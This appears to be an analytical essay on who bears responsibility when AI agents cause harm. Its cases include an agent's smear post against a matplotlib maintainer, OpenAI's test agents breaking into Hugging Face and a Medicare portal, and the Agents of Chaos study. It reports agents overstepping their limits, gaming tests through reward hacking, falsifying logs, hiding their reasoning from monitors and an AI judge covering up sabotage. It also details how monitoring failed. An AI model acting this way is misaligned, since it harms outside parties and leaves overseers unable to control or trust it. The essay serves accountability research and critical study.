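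Anthropic takes this as a sign that users still supervise, but by intervening when something goes wrong instead of checking every step. Its internal figures offer some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If trust is calibrated, people should leave an agent alone more as it gets better. A user who has seen 750 sessions without a deletion also has evidence that deletions are rare. If the model and the work had stayed the same, those sessions would rule out a deletion rate above about 0.4% per session. That might justify letting the agent edit files she can restore, but hardly giving it her only copy of everything.

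The same figures are also compatible with growing complacency. The Decoder wrote that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Someone who approves every action has a chance to look at each one, while someone who interrupts 9% of turns lets the other 91% run to the end. Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In about 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but that doesn't make the drop safer, since mistakes are probably harder to spot in complex tasks.

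The comparison with new users may also make experienced users look like better supervisors than they are, because somebody who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day may have stopped reading. The most experienced users were heavy users, who may have been unusually willing to trust an agent from their first day. The approval data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions however well they supervised.

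An interruption rate doesn't measure how well a user supervises an agent. Suppose the agent oversteps in 20 of every 1,000 turns. A new user interrupts 50 of those turns and catches 12 of the 20 oversteps. A year later she interrupts 90 turns in 1,000 but catches only 6 oversteps, because most of the extra interruptions are about slowness.

To tell the two readings apart, researchers need to know what share of harmful actions users stop before they take effect, and how that share changes with experience. They could plant harmless oversteps with users' consent, but they would have to follow the same people over time. In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. That is fewer than two sessions per person on average, too few to show much about how one person's habits change.

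Data on when users switch approvals off would also help. Calibrated users would do so mainly where a sandbox or backup limits the loss, and would become stricter after a bad experience or when a new model had a worse record. If people who moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol kept the same permissions after reading OpenAI's card, that would suggest complacency.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, since it sells an agent that is more useful with fewer approvals, but it is probably right about most actions. However, interrupting an agent works poorly against something like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. A narrower rule could require approval only for actions that cannot be undone. Only 0.8% of the actions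 by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, so such a rule would stop an agent about once in 125 actions. But these actions can be hard to identify. Deleting Railway's volume would have looked reversible to anyone who thought the backups were stored elsewhere.

### What a contract can settle

A customer who wants compensation usually has to start with the vendor's terms of service. Terms for business software commonly make the customer responsible for how it uses the product, state that the product is not guaranteed to be free of errors, and limit damages to roughly what the customer has paid. Under such terms, a company in PocketOS's position might recover only a few months' fees, even if the vendor was mostly at fault.

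Such terms bind only the parties that agreed to them. A car rental company did not agree to Cursor's or Railway's terms by using PocketOS, and neither did a driver whose reservation disappeared. The terms would not by themselves prevent either from suing, but both would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, and courts are often reluctant to find one when the only harm is financial. The rental company would have an easier claim against PocketOS, because the two had a contract. PocketOS could then owe its customers more than it could recover from its own suppliers.

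Courts also refuse to enforce some terms between the parties themselves. In New York, a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence, which means something close to recklessness. A developer whose own tests had shown a rise in destructive actions would be in a weak position there if it had done nothing, but a much stronger one if it had warned its users and offered them a sandbox. Australian consumer law, which also covers some business purchases, gives buyers certain guarantees that a seller cannot exclude.

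Public authorities are not parties to these contracts either. A state attorney general who believes a vendor misled its customers about safety can bring a case under consumer protection law, even if every customer accepted the risk in the vendor's terms. Such a case might depend more on the vendor's advertising than on its terms. Crane complained of an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". A vendor that advertises protections its agent can bypass may have trouble relying on a disclaimer elsewhere on its website.

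None of this would get the wholesaler her money quickly. If her agent's vendor excludes liability for lost data, she should assume she will bear the whole loss when she decides which runs to review.

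## Unattended personal agents and the operator who did not know

Someone who never agreed to a vendor's terms may be free to sue, but first has to find out whom to sue. In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, and nobody knew who was running it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month, and maintainers like him decide which changes go into it.

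### A rejected contribution

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three follow-up posts describe his encounter with an agent called MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run an agent on their own computer with whichever AI model they choose. The agent submitted a small change to make some of matplotlib's code faster. Shambaugh had found this improvement himself, and had spent longer measuring and describing it than he would have needed to make the change. He had left it for a new programmer to learn from. Matplotlib also required a human who understood the change to vouch for any new code, so he rejected the contribution as a matter of routine.

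The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and claimed he had rejected the code because AI threatened his self-worth. The agent had searched his past contributions and the internet for material, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised for a response that was "personal and unfair", according to a copy of the apology on Longterm Wiki, but it left the post online and kept submitting code to other projects.

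About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw about the attack sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and had to withdraw the article. Matplotlib's maintainers eventually decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they would not have accepted the code from a human either.

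### The operator's statement

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about its work. The operator claimed to have mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me", and when it reported the angry reaction to its attack, "you should act more professional". The operator left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

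The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down and to champion free speech. An OpenClaw agent can rewrite this file itself, and the operator did not know when those two instructions had appeared. Shambaugh found the file surprisingly ordinary. It contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate wording people use to get around a model's safety training.

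Outsiders can check only some of this. The contribution was on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's developers work, and GitHub records what each account does and when.

| Claim | Evidence apart from the operator's word |
|---|---|
| The account submitted the code and linked to the attack | GitHub's public record |
| Software was doing most of the work | The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in |
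| The operator neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand | Nothing that rules out a short instruction |
| The operator rarely supervised the agent | No logs of their messages are public |
| The agent ran on an isolated machine and switched between several companies' models | None |
| The personality file is genuine | The agent had posted a matching copy without the last few lines, but the operator could post to the same blog |

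One line of the operator's denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which literally means that the operator did direct the agent's responses. The operator almost certainly left out a "not", since the statements on either side are denials.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The agent had produced long, researched posts faster than a person could, in a style quite unlike the operator's. But the operator was anonymous, waited six days, and gave only what Shambaugh considered a half-hearted apology.

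He also argued that it makes little practical difference whether the operator ordered the attack, because people can now easily use agents to harass strangers either way. He may be right about the danger, but the answer matters a great deal for blame. If the operator ordered the attack, a person used a tool to smear somebody, and we can condemn that without a new theory of responsibility. Blame is harder to assign if the operator told the truth and did not order it.

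### How open-source projects assign responsibility

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the AI policies of six open-source organisations. It scores each policy from 0 to 5 on several measures, including who is responsible for a contribution and how the organisation enforces its rules. A score of 3 means a rule is mandatory but does not distinguish an agent from a human using AI. A 4 means the rule explicitly covers agents, and a 5 means it also includes a way to check or enforce compliance.

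| Organisation | Autonomous agents | Responsibility | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Banned | 4 | 3 |
| matplotlib | Banned | 4 | 5 |
| OpenInfra | No ban | 3 | 2 |
| SymPy | Not covered | 2 | 2 |
| Apache Software Foundation | Not covered | 2 | 2 |
| Linux Foundation | Not covered | 2 | 1 |

The four organisations without a ban make "the contributor" responsible and have no rule for a contribution with no human behind it. SymPy, an algebra library, faced this problem when the agent that had attacked Shambaugh submitted code there within days of the attack. SymPy had adopted an AI policy only weeks earlier, assuming that a human would operate the tool. Its contributors rejected the code anyway, but someone pointed out on the mailing list that "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita then proposed an amendment to cover agents. SymPy closed the proposal without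 adopting it, and the question was still open in May. Manita therefore had a stake in one of the six cases, and Manita and Amari recommend that independent researchers repeat the scoring.

Matplotlib had the toughest enforcement of the six, and its ban kept the agent's code out. But the agent published its attack because Shambaugh had enforced the ban, and while a project can close a request or report an account, it has no power over somebody's blog. Manita and Amari found nothing in the policies or in the regulatory frameworks they reviewed that addressed an agent attacking someone other than its user.

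Making the contributor responsible also achieves little if nobody can identify the contributor. LLVM, which makes tools for building programming languages, partly avoids this problem by requiring contributors to be able to answer reviewers' questions about their code without going back to the AI. If nobody can, LLVM can reject the code without tracing anyone. This also protects reviewers' time, which AI has made scarcer. The software project curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws after they began arriving at about eight times the normal rate and none proved genuine, compared with at least 15% previously.

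### Two weeks with six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied what OpenClaw agents do when people other than their operators (the paper calls them "owners") can talk to them. They ran six agents on isolated machines, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and a shared chat server, and they could run any command on their machines. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

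Shapira and colleagues found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a social security number that the researchers had planted in an email, then disclosed it when asked for the whole email. But one agent refused a stranger's request to move a file and warned a second agent, which had already agreed to the same request. The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often.

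In the best-known case, a researcher named Natalie emailed an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret from its owner, Chris. She later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually offered to reset the whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. The reset cut off Ash's access to its email, and Chris had to reinstall software that had taken a long time to set up. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Shapira and colleagues later describe Ash as having deleted the owner's "entire mail server", although the mail itself survived.

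They ask whether the stranger, the agent, the owner, the developers of OpenClaw or the developer of the model is at fault, and leave the question open. Outside an experiment, a stranger in Natalie's position would deserve a good deal of the blame, because she knew the email setup was not hers and the agent had told her how drastic the reset was. She would deserve much less if she had only asked the agent to remove her own email and never heard how it planned to do it.

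Chris had let strangers give instructions to an agent that could run any command, and he could have restricted who instructed it or which commands it ran. But writing "obey only Chris" in the agent's instructions might not have been enough. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's messages as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably verify who wrote which part. An ordinary owner who took all the blame for this would be in a moral crumple zone. OpenClaw's developers were better placed to fix the problem, for example by making the program get the owner's approval, through a channel nobody else can use, before it runs a destructive command. So several people are partly to blame, and it is difficult to divide the blame between them.

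The study also bears on whether MJ Rathbun acted alone. The researchers were surprised that their agents rarely took the initiative and kept asking for instructions, even when told to work autonomously. That makes Shambaugh's 75% estimate that MJ Rathbun acted alone look a little high. However, OpenClaw's scheduling feature kept breaking down during the study, and MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have explicitly told the agent not to ask.

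### The responsibility gap

If the operator's statement is true, nobody decided that the agent should attack Shambaugh. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that cases like this leave nobody to hold responsible. The philosopher John Danaher called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times (2023), but researchers now debate it widely.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee what it will do.
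2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted, even in principle.
3. So it is not fair to hold either of them responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias did not think that was realistic.

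The second step fits MJ Rathbun quite well. The agent could rewrite its own personality file, and the operator says they kept changing the model it ran on. Nobody could have predicted that it would write this post about this person.

The argument is weaker on control. The operator could have required the agent to get approval before publishing anything. The agent sometimes asked what to do, and the operator told it to stop asking. An operator can take away an agent's blog or switch it off, although the agent argued, in a comment that Shambaugh quotes, that an operator can do little to correct an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note", meaning a line in its standing instructions. MJ Rathbun's account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

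The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias as claiming that the less people can control a machine, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. This is more plausible than the all-or-nothing version, but it does little to excuse someone who gave up control for convenience.

There was no gap in responsibility once the operator knew about the attack. The operator admits that the agent reported the angry reaction, yet the post stayed up and the agent kept running for days. Leaving a false and hurtful post online after learning of it is a human decision, regardless of how the post was written.

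### Blaming the operator for not watching

A common reply to Matthias is that the blame lies in an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it hits someone, but he is to blame because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, MJ Rathbun's operator chose to run a system they did not understand, with a public blog and almost no supervision. They did not need to predict the post to know that this was risky. As Shambaugh recalls, Anthropic had reported the year before that AI models in its tests threatened to expose an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down, although the company considered the scenarios contrived.

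Knowing that something might go wrong does not make a person blameworthy for everything that does. OpenClaw had been out for only about two weeks, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier case in which an agent had attacked someone like this. An operator might have expected bad code and rude comments without imagining a researched attack on a named person. If the agent had instead robbed a bank, it would seem unfair to blame the operator for the robbery merely because they knew that unattended agents sometimes misbehave.

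How far the operator's ignorance excuses them should depend on whether they could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, which is roughly what courts ask in negligence cases. Requiring them to have foreseen the exact harm would excuse everyone, even a drunk driver, who doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit. But almost everyone would deserve blame if a vague sense that something bad could happen were enough.

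Here the answer is probably yes. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently and to answer comments without checking first. An unfair post about a critic of the agent's work was one of the more obvious risks. The case is stronger if the operator wrote the instruction not to stand down. Shambaugh thinks the attack was a predictable result of the personality file if the operator wrote the file more or less as published. If the agent added that instruction itself, the operator's main fault was failing to read a file they knew the agent could change.

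Luck makes blame harder to assign. According to Shambaugh, OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Many of its users presumably supervised their agents as little as MJ Rathbun's operator did, and most of those agents attacked nobody. If blame depends on carelessness, the operator was no worse than those users until the post appeared. It would be odd to blame them all heavily, but blaming each of them a little seems too mild for what happened to Shambaugh.

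One solution is to separate blame from the duty to repair the harm. A guest who trips on a loose carpet and breaks a vase may have done nothing wrong, but should still offer to replace it. Likewise, MJ Rathbun's operator could owe Shambaugh a retraction, an honest account of what happened and perhaps payment for his time, even if the attack was just bad luck. It seems fairer for this burden to fall on the operator, who chose to run the experiment, than on Shambaugh, who had no say in it. The operator was also best placed to take the post down.

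Matthias's conclusion leaves no room for this, because he claims that the manufacturer and operator cannot fairly be held "morally responsible or liable". His argument is much stronger for blame than for liability. Under strict liability, people already pay for harm they took reasonable care to prevent, and few think this unjust when they chose to run the risk for their own benefit. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) later suggested that the gap might be manageable. He proposed criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility, and thought that Bernd Stahl's "quasi-responsibility", a limited form that people could ascribe to a computer without treating it as a person, might also help. That might help track what a machine did, but a computer with no money cannot compensate anyone, so a person or company would still have to pay.

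### What could have stopped the post

The attack was already online before anyone owed Shambaugh an apology or compensation. Under the accountability asymmetry that DeBardeleben describes, the prospect of liability does not restrain an agent when it acts, even if the agent can predict the resulting outrage. DeBardeleben considers whether developers could give agents a stake in their own survival or reputation, but warns that such an agent might resist shutdown or hide its mistakes.

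DeBardeleben would instead have someone or something besides the agent itself approve its actions. MJ Rathbun could have drafted its posts but left any that named a person for somebody else to publish. Ash asked for confirmation before it reset the email, but it asked the stranger who wanted the email gone. A second AI model could do some of the checking, though it may share the first one's faults. DeBardeleben cites a simulated experiment at Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it had the same objection.

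DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory and writes mainly about scientific computing, where an institution is responsible for each agent and has reason to install such checks. A hobbyist who expects to remain anonymous has much less reason to install them. In the matplotlib case, the prospect of liability did not restrain the agent or, apparently, the person running it.

Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and their owners traceable and liable, with platforms obliged to enforce them. Such rules would give hobbyists a reason to supervise their agents before anything goes wrong. But a platform cannot always tell an agent's account from a person's, so it might have to check the identity of every user, including the many programmers who contribute under pseudonyms.

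## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models, datasets and code. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, since it had built the models, set the tasks and provided the computers. It also employed people to respond when something went wrong on its network. A hobbyist running an agent on a home computer might be excused for knowing very little about it, but OpenAI could not.

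### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes the runs as routine testing. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find a software weakness and use it to break in. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It turns off the filters that normally block hacking requests because it wants to know what the model can do without them.

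OpenAI gave each agent permission to attack the target in its own task. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, though some could install software from a shared internal service. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given them permission to attack Hugging Face.

Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers later accused of deleting their files. The other, a research model of similar size, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

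### The warnings and the break-in

The first signs came from training runs. On 8 May, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to get onto the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the shared service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board.

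OpenAI's report does not suggest that anyone noticed those first notes when they appeared. The table lists only what somebody at the company knew at the time.

| Date | What OpenAI staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team had seen an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert had led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
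| 5 July | Someone had taken administrator control of the shared service, which had crashed under the agents' activity | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with fixes; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert had pointed to unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, which staff traced to ExploitGym | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert |
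| 20 July | Files that the agents had saved contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face and made the connection |

The agents had regained internet access by 8 July, about a day after testing resumed. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling a single program to having administrator access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

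Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents nine days after they got in and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The alert of 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. Without these attacks, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the break-in, although Hugging Face's investigation had also found a lead, the address of an OpenAI service.

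### What a careful operator would have done

The team that noticed the odd behaviour in late May saw agents communicating and going online when OpenAI had meant to isolate them. It would be harsh to blame the team for failing to predict an attack on another company, but a careful operator would have told the people responsible for containment and checked whether agents in other runs were doing the same. Both steps would have taken little effort.

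The decision of 27 June is harder to defend, and OpenAI does not explain the advice to let the run continue. Perhaps the staff expected agents in a hacking test to probe a network. That would be understandable if the agents were probing their assigned targets, but they were using a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Stopping the run would have delayed a test, but letting the models keep running without their usual filters exposed OpenAI, and anyone the agents could reach, to losses that nobody had estimated.

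OpenAI responded seriously on 5 July. It rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found and reported one of them to the software's maker. But it seems to have missed that the agents were looking for weaknesses, so they were likely to find the next one too. It would have been safer to keep them away from the shared service until OpenAI understood why they had taken it over.

Restarting with a small trial would also have been sensible, but it might have been falsely reassuring, because only a small share of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board after the restart and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood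 Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's president, Chris Painter, put the number of agents that OpenAI launched at about 10,000, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. If so, about 12% used the board and 7% joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt put the number at "tens of thousands", which would make both shares smaller.

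An operator could not use either share as a failure rate to plan the next run, because the agents' failures were not independent. One agent started the main board, and others joined when they came across it. Hundreds of clean runs by agents working alone would be weak evidence of how thousands behave together.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. Different people had seen different parts of the problem. This is a fair excuse for some of those people but a weak one for the company, which decides who reports to whom. The on-call staff who let the run continue could easily end up in a moral crumple zone. When OpenAI published its report in August, it was still developing rules on which agent behaviour must be escalated.

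OpenAI may also have known more than the table shows. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew of this by June and took steps to cut off access. If they are right, OpenAI had evidence before the ExploitGym alert that its agents were misusing someone else's website. The senator's office asked OpenAI when it knew, but the letter does not establish the answer.

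### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected" combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and some of these may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

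Training had made the agents more likely to cheat. OpenAI found cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a hidden piece of software by testing how it responded. The agent instead got access to the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded this, reinforcing such behaviour. OpenAI's later review found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident.

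The individual conditions were not rare, though their combination may have been. More than a fifth of the test consisted of tasks that no model had solved, OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. METR (2026) had also warned publicly in its June progress report that "more robust rogue deployments", meaning agents running without permission and hard to shut down, would become much more plausible within months.

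The first accounts of the agents' motives were fairly mild. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have thought of this as cheating. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues, who had transcripts of the agents' reasoning, give a less forgiving account. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. They also seem to have focused more on how the automatic scorer worked than on the answers. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, agents had developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face partly to get around that check. As far as the investigators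 know, OpenAI had never built it.

If the agents knew they were going too far, a clearer instruction might not have stopped them. The newsletter Platformer notes that the investigators found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

### What OpenAI was monitoring

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had focused them on the coding agents its staff used and largely neglected research runs. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the tools and instructions from its commercial coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%.

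Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the people who received the one on 27 June identified the message board but let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds gaps in governance as well as in monitoring.

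In his letter, Blumenthal also accuses OpenAI of restricting the independent audit. The investigators' description partly supports this. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from the last week of that period. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removal. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say some of their drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

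On the other hand, OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues back twice after they raised questions, and gave them more data. They praised its cooperation, and within the agreed scope the criticism seems overstated. But the scope left out the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies, which is a bigger problem for anyone trying to assign responsibility. No outsider has checked whether OpenAI's account of the warnings is complete, although the company has an obvious interest in how those warnings look.

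The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training runs that caused it and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR's own investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Whether people could have watched the agents

Painter told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

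The numbers support what he said. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main board in a little over five days, or about nine a minute. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take nearly 600 hours, not counting the records of what the agents did.

It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for failing to read every message as it appeared. But the most important decisions came on 27 June and again before the restart on 7 July, when people had to decide whether a test should continue after its agents had broken out of their limits. They had hours or days to decide, and they did not need to read every message first.

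OpenAI also chose how many agents to start, how long to let them work and which safeguards to turn off. If it could not supervise 10,000 agents, it could have run fewer. Its best reply is that a restrained test would underestimate what a model can do, which could lead OpenAI to release the model with safeguards too weak to protect the public. That is a good reason to run demanding tests. It applies less to the research model, which OpenAI did not plan to release, though the results could have helped it prepare for later models.

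So the difficulty of supervising agents is a reason not to start a run unless they would be contained even if nobody were watching. In May, OpenAI may reasonably have believed they would be. But by 7 July, it had just dealt with agents that had taken over part of the system meant to contain them, and fixing the known weaknesses was not enough to restore that confidence.

Using AI to supervise AI does not fully solve the problem. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Platformer reports that the team could not rule out that these agents had deceived them. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries the original agents had falsified, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. These two statements are hard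 to reconcile, and an operator who plans to rely on logs needs to know which is right.

Monitoring a model's reasoning also depends on that reasoning being readable. At the same hearing, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he replied, according to Liu. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English.

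### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family. The company allows affected models back into use only case by case, with restricted networks, monitoring and review. It also blocked ExploitGym and put high-risk runs behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single failure should no longer let an agent out.

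A new rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying behaviour. If the teams alerted to a severe case cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A pause within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, but far too slow for something like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end runs automatically if nobody answered an alert.

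Reasoning monitors may be less effective on newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Blumenthal's letter says the company disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. Blumenthal is promoting a bill that would require independent audits, so he has reason to stress the danger. But if his account of the disclosure is right, OpenAI released a harder-to-monitor model about a week after making reasoning monitors central to its safeguards.

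OpenAI was more cautious with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Live Science describes the release both as scrapped and as postponed, and presents the decision as evidence that safety testing worked.

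That seems fair as far as customers are concerned. OpenAI treated a failed test as a reason not to go ahead, which it had not done on 7 July. But withholding a model from the public does not protect outsiders when the developer runs it, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had never been on sale.

Outsiders still know mostly what OpenAI decides to tell them. Painter urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Within days of OpenAI's first announcement in July, members of Congress proposed mandatory security audits. But KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* later described OpenAI's disclosures of further incidents as voluntary and major AI companies' safety agreement with the White House as nonbinding.

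The state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more times than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

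## Outsiders reached by tests and research runs: Medicare, Irregular and the AI Security Institute

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agency learned of this from an OpenAI email almost three months later, whereas Hugging Face had noticed within days that someone had broken into its systems. Neither organization had agreed to take part in OpenAI's research.

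### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI meant its models to answer such questions from published statistics.

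According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures. The site refused some of its requests, but the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It gained access between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (18 June in California).

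Once inside, the agent ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* explains that the portal held no individual data. Patients' records were safe because the government kept them elsewhere, so the case doesn't show that the agent would have left them alone.

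Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles at first described the agents' dealings with three other government websites as "entirely normal". But OpenAI later said that agents had queried a reporting system at Victoria's health department with an access key they had found exposed, and that whether they should have had the information depends on the department's policies. The wholesaler's bookkeeping agent used the supplier's password in much the same way.

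Documents that the government released in November show how slowly the news travelled.

| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
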